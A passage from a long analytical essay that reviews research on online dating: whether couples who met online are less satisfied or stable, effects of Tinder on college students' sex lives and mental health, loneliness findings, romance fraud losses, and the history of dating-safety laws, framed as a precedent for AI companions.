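Paul attributed the results to the number of alternatives people can see online, and compared dating to shopping for clothes: "We always think that the better dress is in the next shop."

Rosenfeld tried to reproduce her results and couldn't. The Huffington Post says she controlled for other variables, but the percentages it reports look unadjusted, and they follow the pattern we would expect from differences in relationship length. Couples together for 19 years are more likely to have married than couples together for four, and those still married after that long are less likely to divorce in the next few years.

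Some of her percentages must also be based on very small numbers. Only 289 people in the survey had met their partner online. If 32% of them were married, that makes about 92 marriages. A break-up rate of 8% would then mean about seven break-ups, and three fewer would have cut the rate almost by half.

### Quicker to marry

Rosenfeld's data also contradict the idea that people who meet online are slow to commit. Among heterosexual couples who weren't yet married in 2009, those who had met online had about twice the odds of marrying in any given month as those who had met offline. The odds ratio was 1.98, or 1.86 after adjustment, which falls just short of statistical significance.

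The difference came from couples who had met through dating sites. Their odds of marrying were 3.19 times those of couples who had met offline, while couples who had met elsewhere online, such as in chat rooms or games, were not clearly different from offline couples. This fits poorly with the theory of choice overload, because dating sites offer more potential partners than any other way of meeting online, so their users should have found it hardest to commit.

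However, the estimate of 3.19 is based on only 13 marriages, and its confidence interval runs from 1.48 to 6.88. For nine of the 13, Rosenfeld knew only the approximate wedding date and had to pick a month at random. He therefore checked the result against what people had said in 2009 about their past, which gave him 814 marriages going back to 1998. In that data, the odds ratio for dating sites was 1.83, with an interval of 1.36 to 2.45. This smaller figure is more reliable, but it covers only couples who were still together in 2009, so it leaves out any who met on a dating site, married quickly and divorced by 2008.

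Even if the difference is real, the sites may not have caused it. One man in the survey met his partner on a Christian website, saw her in person three days later and was engaged within two months. He might have married just as fast if they had met at church. Rosenfeld accepts that people who were ready to marry may have chosen dating sites, and that this could explain the entire difference. He replies that such people must at least have believed the sites would help them, but their belief is weak evidence that the sites did help.

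His other explanation is that dating sites let people learn important things early. A long profile can cover someone's attitude to money or whether they own a gun, which are hard to ask about on a first date. If he is right, couples who met on dating apps may do less well, because the apps dropped most of that information. Yet Rosenfeld wrote in 2017 that harm was "very unlikely" to have emerged since 2009. All the couples he studied had met by March 2009, before Tinder existed, so he was guessing about services he had no data on.

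### Couples who met on apps

Unlike most earlier surveys, the Swiss government's 2018 family survey asked people whether they had met their partner on a dating app or a dating website. *The demography of swiping right* (Potarca, 2020) used it to study 3,245 people who had met their partner in the previous ten years. Of these, 104 had met on an app, 264 on a dating website and 125 elsewhere online.

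Potarca found no clear difference in satisfaction between couples who met on apps and couples who met offline. After adjustment for age, health, length of relationship and other factors, the app couples scored 0.17 points lower on a scale from 0 to 10. There were only 104 app couples, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 0.6 points lower to nearly 0.3 higher. Couples who met on dating websites scored 0.19 points higher than offline couples, which hints at greater satisfaction but could be due to chance.

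One result was less favourable. Among couples who didn't live together, those who had met on apps were less satisfied than those who had met on dating websites. There was no such difference among couples who lived together, and Potarca suggests that unhappy couples had split up before moving in together. The result may also be due to chance, because she compared several groups and one was likely to stand out.

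Couples who met on apps were as likely as those who met offline to intend to marry within two years. Among couples living apart, those who met on apps had almost four times the odds of intending to move in together. Women who met their partner on an app were also more likely to plan a child within three years. Selection probably explains part of this, since Potarca found in a separate Swiss survey that single people on dating apps were keener to have children soon than other single people.

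This is hard to reconcile with Vanity Fair's "dating apocalypse", but it doesn't refute it. Potarca studied people who already had a partner, which left out anyone who had swiped for years without meeting someone or who wanted only casual sex. Couples who intend to move in together may also not do so. Switzerland is fairly conservative about family matters, and Potarca thinks that apps may have different effects where casual dating is more common, such as in the United States.

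### Lower scores in later surveys

Liesel Sharabi and Elizabeth Dorrance-Hall reached a less favourable conclusion in *The online dating effect* (2024). They surveyed 923 married Americans, about half of whom had met online, according to Beliefnet. Far fewer than half of all married Americans met online, so the sample can't have been a simple cross-section of them. The online group rated their marriages as less satisfying and less stable, but the differences were modest and both groups gave fairly high ratings. Beliefnet reported that couples who meet online may be less satisfied, while Simply Psychology, in an article titled *Study Finds Online Dating Relationships Just as Strong, Despite Challenges*, quoted Sharabi's hope that the study would reassure people.

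*Meeting partners online is related to lower relationship satisfaction and love* (Kowal, Sorokowski and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of the later studies. A survey company questioned at least 200 people in each of 50 countries. Of the 10,482 participants, 6,646 had a partner, and 16% of those had met their partner online, ranging from 7% in Ghana to 33% in Poland. Kowal and colleagues compared satisfaction only among people whose relationships began in 2010 or later, because meeting online was too rare before then.

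They describe the samples as nationally representative, which is an overstatement. In every country, the company aimed to draw a quarter of respondents from each of four age groups, even though Ghana's population is much younger than Poland's. All respondents also belonged to an online panel, so people without internet access, who are more likely to have met their partners offline, could not take part.

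Respondents rated their satisfaction with their relationship from 1 to 5. After the researchers adjusted for gender, age, social status and length of relationship, the average was 4.20 for people who had met online and 4.28 for those who had met offline. Eight people in every 100 answering one point lower would produce a gap of that size. The gaps in intimacy, passion and commitment, which the researchers measured with a longer questionnaire, were between 0.06 and 0.08.

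Kowal and colleagues nevertheless call their effects "small to medium", because they also report a Cohen's *d* of 0.43 for satisfaction and 0.51 for commitment. Cohen's *d* is the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the answers are spread. If a gap of 0.08 gives a *d* of 0.43, the standard deviation must be about 0.19.

People's individual answers can't have been that close together. Respondents could choose only whole numbers, so answers averaging 4.25 are closest together when a quarter of people answer 5 and the rest answer 4. That gives a standard deviation of 0.43, more than twice the 0.19 required. Even then, *d* would be less than 0.2.

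The paper's regression gives a more believable gap in satisfaction of 0.091 standard deviations. That implies a standard deviation of about 0.9 points, which is normal for a question like this. The regression estimate is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is fairly unlikely to be due to chance, whereas a *d* of 0.43, with the margin of error the paper gives, would be about 12 times its standard error and practically impossible to get by chance.

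The main text doesn't explain the calculation, but the researchers most likely divided the gap by the spread of something that varies less than people's answers do, such as national averages or their statistical model's predictions. The choice of figure greatly changes how large the difference seems. If you picked one person from each group at random, a *d* of 0.43 means the person who met their partner offline would be the more satisfied about 62 times in 100. With a *d* of 0.09, it would be about 53 times in 100, which is close to an even chance.

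### Have the results really changed?

The surveys used different scales, so the gaps are easier to compare as a share of the distance from the lowest possible score to the highest:

| Survey | People who met online | Gap from people who met offline | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cacioppo and colleagues | Americans married 2005–2012 | +0.16 (1 to 7) | +2.7% |
| Potarca, dating websites | Swiss couples who met within ten years | +0.19 (0 to 10) | +1.9% |
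| Potarca, dating apps | Swiss couples who met within ten years | −0.17 (0 to 10) | −1.7% |
| Kowal and colleagues | Couples formed since 2010 in 50 countries | −0.08 (1 to 5) | −2.0% |

All the gaps are smaller than 3% of the scale, and chance could explain both of the Swiss ones. Kowal and colleagues reviewed earlier research and listed three studies that found no difference in satisfaction, including Potarca's, and two that found couples who met offline were more satisfied. So results for couples who met online may have worsened slightly since 2013, but the surveys covered different countries, and some included only married people. No one has asked similar samples the same question over time.

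If there was a change, the move from dating sites to apps is an obvious possible cause. Kowal and colleagues suggest that swiping encourages quick decisions based on looks, and Potarca's dating-website couples scored higher than her app couples. But Kowal and colleagues didn't ask which service people who met online had used, and two of their other results fit this explanation poorly. The gap in satisfaction was clear only among people over about 32, although young adults took up apps most eagerly. The gap also didn't vary noticeably with the length of the relationship, even though couples who met online in 2011 are much more likely to have used a website than those who met in 2022.

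The users may have changed as well. In the survey by Cacioppo and colleagues, people who met online had higher incomes and were more likely to have a job than people who met offline. In the 50-country survey, they had lower social status. Both teams adjusted for such differences, but users may also have changed in ways the teams didn't measure, such as how much they wanted a lasting relationship. Early users who put up with fees and long questionnaires were probably serious about finding someone. As free apps brought in a wider range of people, couples who met online would lose that advantage. This can explain why they would stop doing better than couples who met offline. For them to do worse, the new users would have to be less interested in lasting relationships than people who meet offline.

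Sharabi and Dorrance-Hall attribute some of the lower satisfaction to stigma, because friends and relatives may be less supportive of a couple who met online. Sharabi told PsyPost (2023) that other causes could include a wide choice of partners that makes relationships feel "more disposable" over time. Stigma might well hurt some couples, but it can't easily explain why results got worse. Americans disapproved of online dating more in 2005 than in 2015, so couples who met online and married in 2005 should have suffered most, but Cacioppo and colleagues found such couples slightly happier than others. A lack of mutual friends is a more plausible reason for weak support, but early online couples lacked them too, so it doesn't easily explain the worse results either.

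Another possibility is that people who meet online have less in common. In Potarca's survey, app couples had nearly twice the odds of pairing a graduate with a non-graduate, usually a woman with a degree and a man without one. Kowal and colleagues think such differences make it harder for a couple to share routines and values. Yet Potarca's app couples were not clearly less satisfied, and partners with different levels of education may still agree about most things that matter to them. Kowal and colleagues didn't ask about people's partners, so they couldn't test this explanation.

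The gap could also arise even if meeting online made nobody less happy, because surveys of current couples miss those who have parted. Suppose 100 couples who met online and 100 who met offline start out equally happy, with 70 in each group rating their relationship 5 and 30 rating it 3. By the time of the survey, 20 of the unhappy offline couples have parted, but only 10 of the unhappy online couples, perhaps because they got together more recently. The remaining couples would average 4.75 offline and 4.56 online, a gap more than twice as large as the one measured in the 50-country study.

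The bias can also work the other way. If couples who met online leave bad relationships faster, those still together will be happier than the whole group who met online, and a survey will understate any harm. Kowal and colleagues tried to correct for this by weighting their sample so that the online and offline groups matched in age, gender, social status and length of relationship. The weighting makes the surviving couples in each group more alike, but the sample still leaves out couples who separated.

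To learn whether couples who met on apps are less stable, researchers need to follow them from early in their relationships, as Rosenfeld did with couples who met on dating sites. The newer HCMST sample, recruited in 2017, is much better suited to this than the one he used because it includes couples who met on apps. But it could reveal a modest difference only if enough of those couples broke up. The earlier sample had too few break-ups to do so, with 94 among all couples who met online.

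## Friends, loneliness and the well-being of users

Studies of couples can't show whether looking for a partner online makes people lonelier or takes them away from their friends. They also leave out everyone who used a dating site or app and stayed single. The fear of isolation is older than dating apps and was at first about the internet as a whole.

### The Pittsburgh families

Much of the early evidence for that fear came from a study by Robert Kraut and colleagues of 93 Pittsburgh families who were new to the internet. The families included 256 people, according to an article from Harvard's Belfer Center, but *Internet paradox* (1998), the paper that raised the alarm, drew its results from only 169 people in 73 households. Heavier users became lonelier and more depressed, talked less with relatives at home and saw their social circles shrink.

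Kraut's study did not establish that internet use causes harm, although *In defense of the internet* treats it as the only study to have done so and calls it probably the most influential in internet research. Kraut's team followed people over time and adjusted for how lonely each of them was at the start, which is better than a single survey. But every family got the internet, so the researchers could only compare people who chose to use it a lot with people who chose to use it a little. A teenager who fell out with her friends during the study might have gone online more as a result, and the researchers would have attributed her loneliness to internet use.

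The researchers surveyed the families again in February 1998, two to three years after the families first went online. *Internet Evolution and Social Impact* (Kiesler, Kraut and colleagues, 2001) reports on 208 people who had answered at least two of the three surveys. Over the whole period, heavier internet use had no effect on family conversation or the size of people's social circles. In the first 12 to 18 months, heavier use was linked to increases in depression and loneliness. After that, it was linked to decreases in depression and no longer linked to loneliness.

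Only stress still increased with use. The researchers weren't sure why, though Kraut guessed that going online had become one more chore (*New Study Finds Internet Use To Be Less Depressing, But Stressful*, Carnegie Mellon News, 2001).

Kiesler and colleagues think the internet had changed. In 1995 few of the families' friends and relatives were online, so spending an evening on the internet usually took the families away from them. By 1998 the number of Americans with access at home had more than quadrupled, and people could talk online with those they already knew. This explanation is plausible, but the families also had two more years of practice by then, and the follow-up can't separate the two explanations. Some of the early harm may also have been due to chance, since both the effects and the sample were small.

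The team then tried to run an experiment with new participants, 446 people from households that had recently bought a computer or a television. They offered half of the computer buyers free internet access and the other half $225. Within six months, 84% of the households that took the money had got the internet anyway, compared with 94% of those offered it free. Because access differed so little between the two groups, the researchers went back to comparing heavier and lighter users.

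This time the results were mostly good. Over the year, people who used the internet more gained larger social circles and saw more of their friends and family face to face. They also became more trusting, though they knew less about Pittsburgh and were less keen to stay there.

Extraverts who used the internet heavily became less lonely, while introverts who did so became lonelier. Kiesler and colleagues had considered whether the internet would compensate people who found social life difficult or mainly benefit those who were already sociable, a pattern known as the "rich get richer". Their results fit the second possibility, which is discouraging for anyone who hoped that online dating would help shy people most.

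In 2015 and 2016, researchers still cited the first paper almost twice as often as the follow-up. Some may have cited it to disagree, but anyone who read only the first paper would have believed in harms that its own authors no longer found.

Early evidence about a new technology can therefore go out of date within a few years, because both the technology and its users change. The change could as easily have been for the worse, so this case doesn't show that early alarms are usually false, and a reassuring study of dating sites from 2005 may be just as out of date now. If Kiesler and colleagues are right about the cause, the case also gives little reassurance about AI companions, because a chatbot doesn't become a better way to reach your friends when they start using one too.

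### Friends as matchmakers

Online dating clearly reduced the role of friends and relatives in introducing couples. Meeting online overtook meeting through friends around 2013. According to Rosenfeld and colleagues, friends helped bring together 33% of heterosexual couples who met in 1995 and 20% of those who met in 2017. Over the same period, the share who met through family fell from 15% to 7%, and the share who met through work fell from 19% to 11%.

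Among couples in the 2017 survey who had met online, 89% were complete strangers beforehand, up from 81% in the 2009 survey. The share who had met online with the help of a third person fell from 11.2% to 3.7%. Research on earlier technologies had suggested a different outcome. When telephones spread in the early twentieth century, people mostly used them to call people they already knew. By analogy, the internet might have helped friends matchmake more efficiently, for instance by introducing people on Facebook.

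The second of these changes is based on very few couples, about 20 in the first survey and 12 in the second. In 2017, people also wrote shorter accounts of how they met, averaging 37 words compared with 67 in 2009, so some may have left out a friend who helped. But people also tend to forget friends they no longer see, which makes friends seem less important in older relationships than they were. The true decline in introductions by friends could therefore be larger than the survey estimates.

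Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest several reasons why people stopped asking friends and family for help finding a partner. A friend knows only a few single people and may not know which of them are still single, while a dating service has millions of members. Many people also prefer not to tell their mother what they want in a partner. But family introductions had been declining since 1940, so online dating can't have started the decline.

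Someone who no longer needs friends to find a partner may still see them just as often. Travel websites replaced travel agents with little effect on anyone's social life, but friends do much more than matchmaking, as Rosenfeld and colleagues point out. Couples who meet online lack a mutual friend who can vouch for each of them to the other. They also start with two separate groups of friends. Each partner might gain a second group, or the couple might spend so much time alone together that they see less of both.

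To find out whether online dating leads people to lose friends, researchers would need to measure how much time people spend with friends before and after they start dating online. Rosenfeld and colleagues have no data on this. The Pittsburgh surveys of 1998 and 1999 measured something close to it, but for internet use in general. They found that face-to-face contact rose among heavier users and that television was the only home activity that took up less time overall as people went online. Myers and Hooper's study of the iPhone found signs that people with iPhones spent less time together in person. Both could be right, since a computer in the living room takes time from television, while a phone can take time from any activity. Neither result is about dating, so the claim that online dating leads people to lose friends remains untested.

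### Tinder at American colleges

The evidence is much better on what dating apps did to young people's sex lives and mental health. Büyükeren and colleagues used about 1.1 million responses to an anonymous health survey that American colleges give their students. The responses came from full-time undergraduates at some 500 colleges between 2008 and 2019. About 11% of the students belonged to a fraternity or sorority, the social clubs through which Tinder promoted itself.

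The study depends on those members having used Tinder more than other students did. In 2013, Tinder's representative at Tufts University estimated that 80% of members had the app, compared with 40% of all undergraduates. The representative held fraternity parties that guests could enter only if they downloaded it. Phone records from 2017 and 2018 also show heavier use of Tinder around colleges with fraternities and sororities.

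Members had more sexual partners than other students long before Tinder, so comparing the two groups after 2013 would prove nothing. Comparing members before and after 2013 wouldn't work either, because student life might have changed for other reasons. Büyükeren and colleagues combined the two comparisons in a method called difference-in-differences. In the example below, the starting figures are real and the later ones are invented:

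1. Before Tinder, members had an average of 2 sexual partners a year. Suppose this rose to 2.25 afterwards, an increase of 0.25.
2. Other students had an average of 1.42. Suppose this rose to 1.45, an increase of 0.03, which stands for whatever was changing for students in general.
3. Subtract the second increase from the first. The remaining 0.22 is the estimated effect of the members' greater exposure to Tinder.

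The researchers made this comparison among students at the same college in the same semester, so anything that affected all of a college's students equally, such as a ban on alcohol in dormitories, would cancel out. They also adjusted for age, sex, race, sexual orientation and other characteristics.

The method assumes that, without Tinder, fraternity and sorority members and other students would have changed by the same amount. Nobody can check this directly, but the gap in sexual activity between the two groups was fairly steady from 2008 until spring 2013. It widened just as Tinder became popular, after the app introduced swiping in May 2013 and released an Android version in July. The share of students who joined fraternities and sororities, and the kinds of students who joined, hardly changed.

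A harder problem is that other students used Tinder too. Members' use of the app might also have changed life for everyone on campus, including the non-members they were compared with. Büyükeren and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis, comparing members only with non-members at colleges where about 2% of students belonged to a fraternity or sorority, and got nearly the same results. The method still measures only the effect of using Tinder more than other students did, so it would miss any effect that was equal for members and non-members everywhere.

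These are the main results:

| | All students in the survey | Change among members, relative to other students |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual partners in the past year | 1.49 | +0.22 |
| Had sex in the past year | 67.4% | +3.1 points |
| Living with a partner | 11.4% | no clear change |
| Had relationship problems in the past year | 31.6% | no clear change |
| Felt very lonely in the past month | 39.0% | −1.0 point |
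| Felt severely depressed in the past month | 18.7% | −1.0 point |
| Sexually assaulted in the past year | 8.7% | +1.9 points |
| Chlamydia in the past year | 1.3% | +0.6 points |

These changes are averages over all members, including those who never installed Tinder. If Tinder adoption was 40 percentage points higher among members, the effect on each additional user would be two and a half times as large, or about 0.56 extra partners a year. But that 40-point figure is one representative's estimate at one college.

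### More sex, unevenly spread

Critics who expected apps to increase casual sex were right about these students. The effect was still present in 2019, and it was larger among students early in college and at big universities, where people know fewer of the people around them. It was smaller in the South, where attitudes to sex are more conservative.

The study found no sign of the harm to lasting relationships that the same critics expected. Members were about as likely as before to be in a relationship or to live with a partner, and no more likely to describe a relationship as difficult or abusive. Few students marry or live together, so these results can't show how their relationships had turned out by age 30.

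The extra partners went disproportionately to students who already had several. The share of members with at least one partner in the past year rose by 3.1 percentage points, on a base of 67%. The share with more than five rose by 1.5 points on a base of only 4.3%, a much larger proportional increase. The published figures imply that more than half of the additional partners were a student's fourth or later that year, compared with about a quarter of all partners in the survey. The increases tended to be larger among men.

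Büyükeren and colleagues compare this with the way television and recorded music let a few stars reach a huge audience. The share of members who had any partner at all also went up, as did the number of partners among non-members at colleges with many fraternities. These results don't support some critics' stronger claim that a few men on the apps get all the attention while the rest get none.

### Mental health and assault

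Büyükeren and colleagues combined ten questions, on topics such as hopelessness, anxiety, loneliness and self-harm, into an index of poor mental health. Members' scores improved by 0.033 standard deviations relative to other students. This is a tiny change, enough to move an average student past about one in a hundred of their peers. The improvement was clearest among women.

The researchers checked whether the increase in sex explained the improvement, but adjusting for sexual activity did not reduce it. They suggest that women felt better about themselves because of the attention they received on the app. One student in 2014 called it "a huge ego boost". Slightly fewer women also reported that an eating disorder had hurt their academic work. The attention explanation is a guess, because nobody asked the students whether Tinder had made them feel attractive. Still, the result counts against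 the idea that dating apps caused the decline in young people's mental health over the 2010s. An earlier study using the same kind of index did find harm from Facebook's arrival at American colleges, so the method can detect it.

Sexual assault is the most serious harm in the study. Fraternity and sorority members became 1.9 percentage points more likely to report it, an increase of about a fifth on the average of 8.7%. They also became more likely to report that an assault had affected their academic work. The survey had no question about how victims had met their attackers, so it is unknown how many of the assaults followed a match on Tinder. Campaigns about assault may also have made members more willing to report it, but this would explain some of the increase only if the campaigns affected members more than other students at the same college, and began to do so when Tinder launched.

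Average mental health could improve slightly even as assaults rose because most students were not assaulted. The improvement was larger when the researchers excluded students who had been assaulted. An average can therefore look reassuring while a minority of users suffer badly.

Part of the rise in chlamydia is probably due to more testing, since the share of members who had ever taken an HIV test also rose, by 1.6 points. People with more partners have good reason to get tested, and those who get tested discover infections that would otherwise go unnoticed.

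### Beyond fraternities and sororities

Members of these clubs are unusual even among students. They go to a lot of parties, and when Tinder arrived, many of its users were nearby students their own age. To see whether Tinder affected other students in the same way, Büyükeren and colleagues compared whole colleges with many members to colleges with few.

Students had more partners and more chlamydia at colleges with more members, as expected. They also became more likely to live with a partner, by an estimated half a percentage point or so at an average college, where a tenth of students are members. This is the study's only sign that Tinder helped people form lasting relationships, but it is weaker evidence than the comparison within colleges, because colleges differ in many ways that could affect how students live.

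The comparison of colleges showed no clear change in mental health or sexual assault, but it is too imprecise to settle either question. Its margin of error for assault includes the 1.9-point increase found among members, and its margin for mental health includes both the improvement found among members and a larger decline.

The results are even harder to apply to older people. A student who gets no matches can still go to a party that week, and she has used the app for a few years at most. A divorced man of 45 in a small town may have spent ten years on apps with little success. The study also ends in 2019 and covers only Tinder, plus any effect Bumble had after it copied Tinder's strategy of recruiting through sororities.

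### Why app users seem unhappier

Most other research on dating apps and mental health reaches more negative conclusions. *Dating apps and their relationship with body image, mental health and wellbeing* (Bowman, Drummond and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies. Of the 22 that looked at body image, 19 linked app use to poorer body image. The evidence on mental health was more mixed, with 14 of 29 studies finding a negative link.

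Two meta-analyses, which pool results from many studies, found that app users are worse off in some respects. *The Mental Health and Well-Being Outcomes of Swiping-Based Dating App Use* combines 27 studies of 21,263 people. Users scored 0.32 standard deviations worse than non-users on body image problems, which means a random user would score worse than a random non-user about 59 times in 100. The gap was larger, at 0.44, for compulsive or poorly controlled behaviour, but for general well-being it was small and could be due to chance.

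Liesel Sharabi led the other meta-analysis, which covers 17 years of research and about 26,000 people. According to *Are you stuck in the dating app burnout cycle?* (2026), app users were lonelier, more anxious and more depressed than non-users. The two analyses probably include many of the same studies, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other.

Bowman (2025) acknowledges in *Are dating apps affecting your body image?* that nearly all the studies in the Bowman review questioned people only once. A 2020 survey of 437 Australians is typical. Western Sydney University's *New study links swipe-based dating apps to poor mental health* reports that current users were two and a half times as likely as others to be psychologically distressed. Yet 40% of current and past users thought the apps had been good for their self-esteem.

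Dating app users could be unhappier than non-users even if the apps did them no harm. One reason is that most users are single, and single people are lonelier on average than people with partners. Suppose that 30% of single people and 10% of people with partners are often lonely, whether or not they use the apps. If 90% of users and 30% of non-users are single, then 28% of users and 16% of non-users would often be lonely. Comparing single users with single non-users would avoid this problem.

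It wouldn't avoid the second problem, that unhappy single people may be more likely to join. Someone who feels unattractive may prefer to approach people online, and someone who has just had a painful break-up has an obvious reason to sign up.

The third reason is that people who find partners leave the apps. A woman who meets her husband in her first month deletes Tinder and is counted as a non-user, while a man who has found nobody after five years is still counted as a user. The better an app is at finding people partners, the larger the share of its current users who haven't found one, so surveys of current users will make it look worse than it is. The Tinder study largely avoids this bias because it included all students who answered the survey, whether or not they had ever used the app.

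Measurement is another weakness. *Problematic Online Dating* (Thomas, 2025) reviews research on people who seem addicted to dating apps, and criticises questionnaires that mix up how people use the apps with the harm they suffer. If a questionnaire classes people as problem users partly because the apps upset them, it is bound to show that problem users are upset. Thomas calls for experiments and for studies that follow people over time. An experiment wouldn't be difficult in principle, since researchers could pay some users to delete their apps for a month and compare them with others who kept theirs.

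The link with body image deserves the most attention because it is the most consistent finding and has an obvious mechanism. Apps show people mostly as photographs, and strangers accept or reject them within seconds. But the decline in eating disorders among sorority members suggests the opposite effect, at least for young women who got a lot of matches. A researcher quoted in Adelaide University's *Swipe right?* expects heavy use to hurt men's self-esteem because they are rejected more often. The apps might therefore make some users feel better about themselves and others feel worse, and an average would hide both effects.

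### Burnout

*Burnt out and still single* (2026), from Sharabi's research group, is one of the few studies to follow dating app users over time. It began with 493 single users and questioned them four times over 12 weeks. They became more emotionally exhausted and felt more and more that their efforts were getting them nowhere. Those who were depressed, anxious or lonely fared worse on both measures.

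Only 190 people remained by the end. Anyone who had met a partner had less reason to keep answering questions about dating apps, so the final group may contain too many people for whom the apps weren't working. The study also had no comparison group of single people who looked for partners in other ways. Twelve weeks of unsuccessful blind dates might be just as exhausting, and it is realistic to feel less successful after searching for three more months without finding a partner.

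The study supports the conclusion that lonely and depressed people find the apps more draining than others do, but it doesn't show that the apps made them lonelier. Sharabi's own view goes further than this evidence. She says apps are in theory a lifeline for people whose mental health makes it hard to meet partners in person, but she thinks using them "basically exacerbated" some of the difficulties these people already had.

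Still, the result resembles what Kiesler and colleagues found among introverts in 1998 and 1999. Online services may be least helpful to people who find it hard to get on with others, because an app can find them a match, but they still have to keep up a conversation and go on the date.

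## Fraud, assault and the rules that followed

Most people who date online never lose money to a fraudster or meet a violent date, so average happiness or mental health is a poor measure of the harm to those who do. Fraud and assault also matter to the argument from precedent because companies and governments could have acted on them. If online dating became tolerable only after companies and governments made it safer, its history is no reason to leave AI companions alone.

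### Romance fraud

In a romance scam, someone using a false identity courts a victim online, often for months, and then asks for money. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, collects reports of these scams through its own website and from other organisations. SCARS Institute's *Romance Scams Rank Number One On Total Reported Losses* reproduces the FTC's early figures, and Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives recent ones. The last column shows losses per report.

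| Period | Reports | Reported losses | Average per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,500 | $33 million | about $3,900 |
| 2018 | over 21,000 | $143 million | about $6,800 |
| January to September 2025 | 55,604 | over $1.16 billion | about $20,900 |

An FTC alert reprinted by Hays Post (2026) lists losses for all of 2025 as "$1.48 million", 22% more than in 2024. That must be a mistake for $1.48 billion, since losses in the first nine months were above $1 billion.

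The typical victim loses far less than the average. In the third quarter of 2025, about 11,200 people reported losing a total of $398 million. The average loss was roughly $35,500, but the median was only $2,218. A small number of very large losses raised the average.

Reported losses therefore grew about 45-fold in ten years. Growth in the number of users can't explain the rise, because the share of American adults who had ever tried online dating only doubled, from 15% in 2015 to 30% in 2022, according to Pew's surveys. But dating services are not responsible for all of the losses. The Next Web's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025* reports that nearly 60% of people who lost money to a romance scam in 2025 said it had begun on social media.

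By contrast, the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) recorded $929 million in losses to "confidence/romance" fraud in 2025, slightly less than the $956 million in 2021. One possible reason is that many scammers now court a victim and then recommend a fake investment, which the FBI may count as investment fraud. Losses in that category reached $8.6 billion in 2025, and nobody knows how much of that began as a courtship. The FBI also shares complaints with the FTC, so adding the two agencies' totals would count some losses twice.

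Both agencies count only what people report. An FTC official quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says* described reported fraud losses as just a fraction of the real ones. If victims are less ashamed of online dating than they were in 2005, more of them may report fraud, which would raise the totals even if fraud had not increased.

Romance scam losses rose by almost the same percentage in Australia as in the United States, which suggests that the latest US increase, at least, isn't just a result of American record-keeping. Australia's National Anti-Scam Centre reported that 1,330 people lost A$28.6 million to these scams in 2025, an average of about A$21,500 each. The total was 21.8% higher than in 2024.

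### Harassment and assault

Pew's July 2022 survey is the best source on harassment because Pew drew its panel at random. Among women under 50 who had dated online, 56% had received a sexually explicit message or picture they hadn't asked for, 43% had been contacted again by someone after saying they weren't interested, and 11% had been threatened with physical harm.

Assault is harder to measure. In 2022 the Australian Institute of Criminology published a survey of nearly 10,000 people who had used dating apps or sites in the previous five years. About a third said that someone they met that way had abused them in person, which includes more than sexual assault. The respondents had volunteered for online panels. In 2019 Columbia Journalism Investigations, a reporting unit at Columbia University, surveyed about 1,200 American women who had dated online. More than a third said that someone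 they met through a dating service had sexually assaulted them. The reporters acknowledged that their survey was not scientific, and women who had been assaulted may have been more willing to answer.

Neither survey can show whether online dating is more dangerous than meeting people in bars or through friends, as early critics believed. Researchers in Utah came closer by reviewing the records of 1,968 people who had a medical examination after an acquaintance sexually assaulted them between 2017 and 2020. In 14% of cases, the assault happened at a first meeting arranged through a dating app. Attackers strangled about a third of those victims, compared with about a fifth of the others. The 14% figure isn't obviously high, given that around 40% of new couples meet online, but it excludes assaults on later dates. The higher rate of strangulation is more worrying, though it applies only to victims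 who sought an examination.

The rise in reported assaults among fraternity and sorority members after Tinder's launch is still the best evidence that an app increased the risk.

### Thirty years of safety measures

The first important American law dealt with international marriage brokers, agencies that introduce American men to women abroad. In 1995 a man in Seattle shot dead his wife, Susana Blackwell, whom he had met through such an agency. In 2000 another man in Washington State murdered his foreign wife, Anastasia King. A previous wife had already obtained a protection order against him. Congress passed the International Marriage Broker Regulation Act, which took effect in 2006. Brokers must check American clients against sex offender registries, ask about arrests and protection orders, and give the woman the results before releasing her contact details. The act exempts ordinary dating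 services such as Match.com. In 2008 Congress's auditors found that federal agencies had carried out only some of its requirements, and nobody seems to have measured whether it prevented any violence.

New Jersey passed the first state law on the safety of ordinary dating sites in 2008, about thirteen years after the sites appeared. The law requires sites to publish safety advice and disclose whether they check members' criminal records, but it doesn't require them to run checks. True.com, a dating site that did run checks, had lobbied for such laws, which would embarrass its competitors. There is no good study of the law's effect.

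Meanwhile, companies had let users block and report each other, though no law required it. The apps' rule that two people must match before exchanging messages probably prevents some harassment too. But the women Pew surveyed in 2022 had these protections, and many still received explicit messages.

In April 2011 a woman in California sued Match.com, alleging that a man she met on the site had assaulted her and that a simple search would have revealed his earlier convictions. Within days Match.com announced that it would check its members against sex offender registries, which it had previously considered too unreliable to use. In 2012 Match.com, eHarmony and a third company made a similar commitment to California's attorney general.

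In 2019 Columbia Journalism Investigations and ProPublica reported that Match Group ran these checks on paying members of Match.com but not on users of its newer services Tinder, OKCupid and Plenty of Fish. The company said its free services didn't collect enough information to screen users. Registry checks would also have missed anyone who used a false name or had never been convicted, and no good estimate exists of how many assaults the checks prevented.

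Laws on fraud warnings took longer still. In 2011 the FBI counted about $50 million in losses to romance scams. In 2016 Vermont began requiring dating services to tell members when they had exchanged messages with someone the service later banned as a suspected fraudster. Such a warning is more useful than general advice because it reaches a possible victim while there may still be time to stop paying. A comparison of losses in Vermont and neighbouring states could show whether the warnings work, but apparently nobody has published one.

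In September 2019 the FTC sued Match Group, alleging that it had profited from fraudsters. Match.com emailed people with free accounts to say that someone was interested in them, but they had to subscribe to find out who. According to the FTC, the interest often came from accounts that the company had already flagged as probable frauds and hid from paying members until it had checked them. The FTC counted nearly 500,000 subscriptions bought within a day of such an email between 2016 and 2018. A judge dismissed the claims about fraudulent accounts in 2022. In 2025 Match Group settled the remaining claims, about its guarantees, billing and cancellation practices, for $14 million.

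The judge relied on Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from most liability for what their users post. Matthew Herrick, a New York man, sued Grindr after his former boyfriend created fake profiles of him on the app. More than a thousand men came to Herrick's home and workplace looking for sex, and he and others complained to Grindr about a hundred times. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of most of his claims under Section 230. Dating companies therefore faced less risk of being held liable to victims than most makers of dangerous products do.

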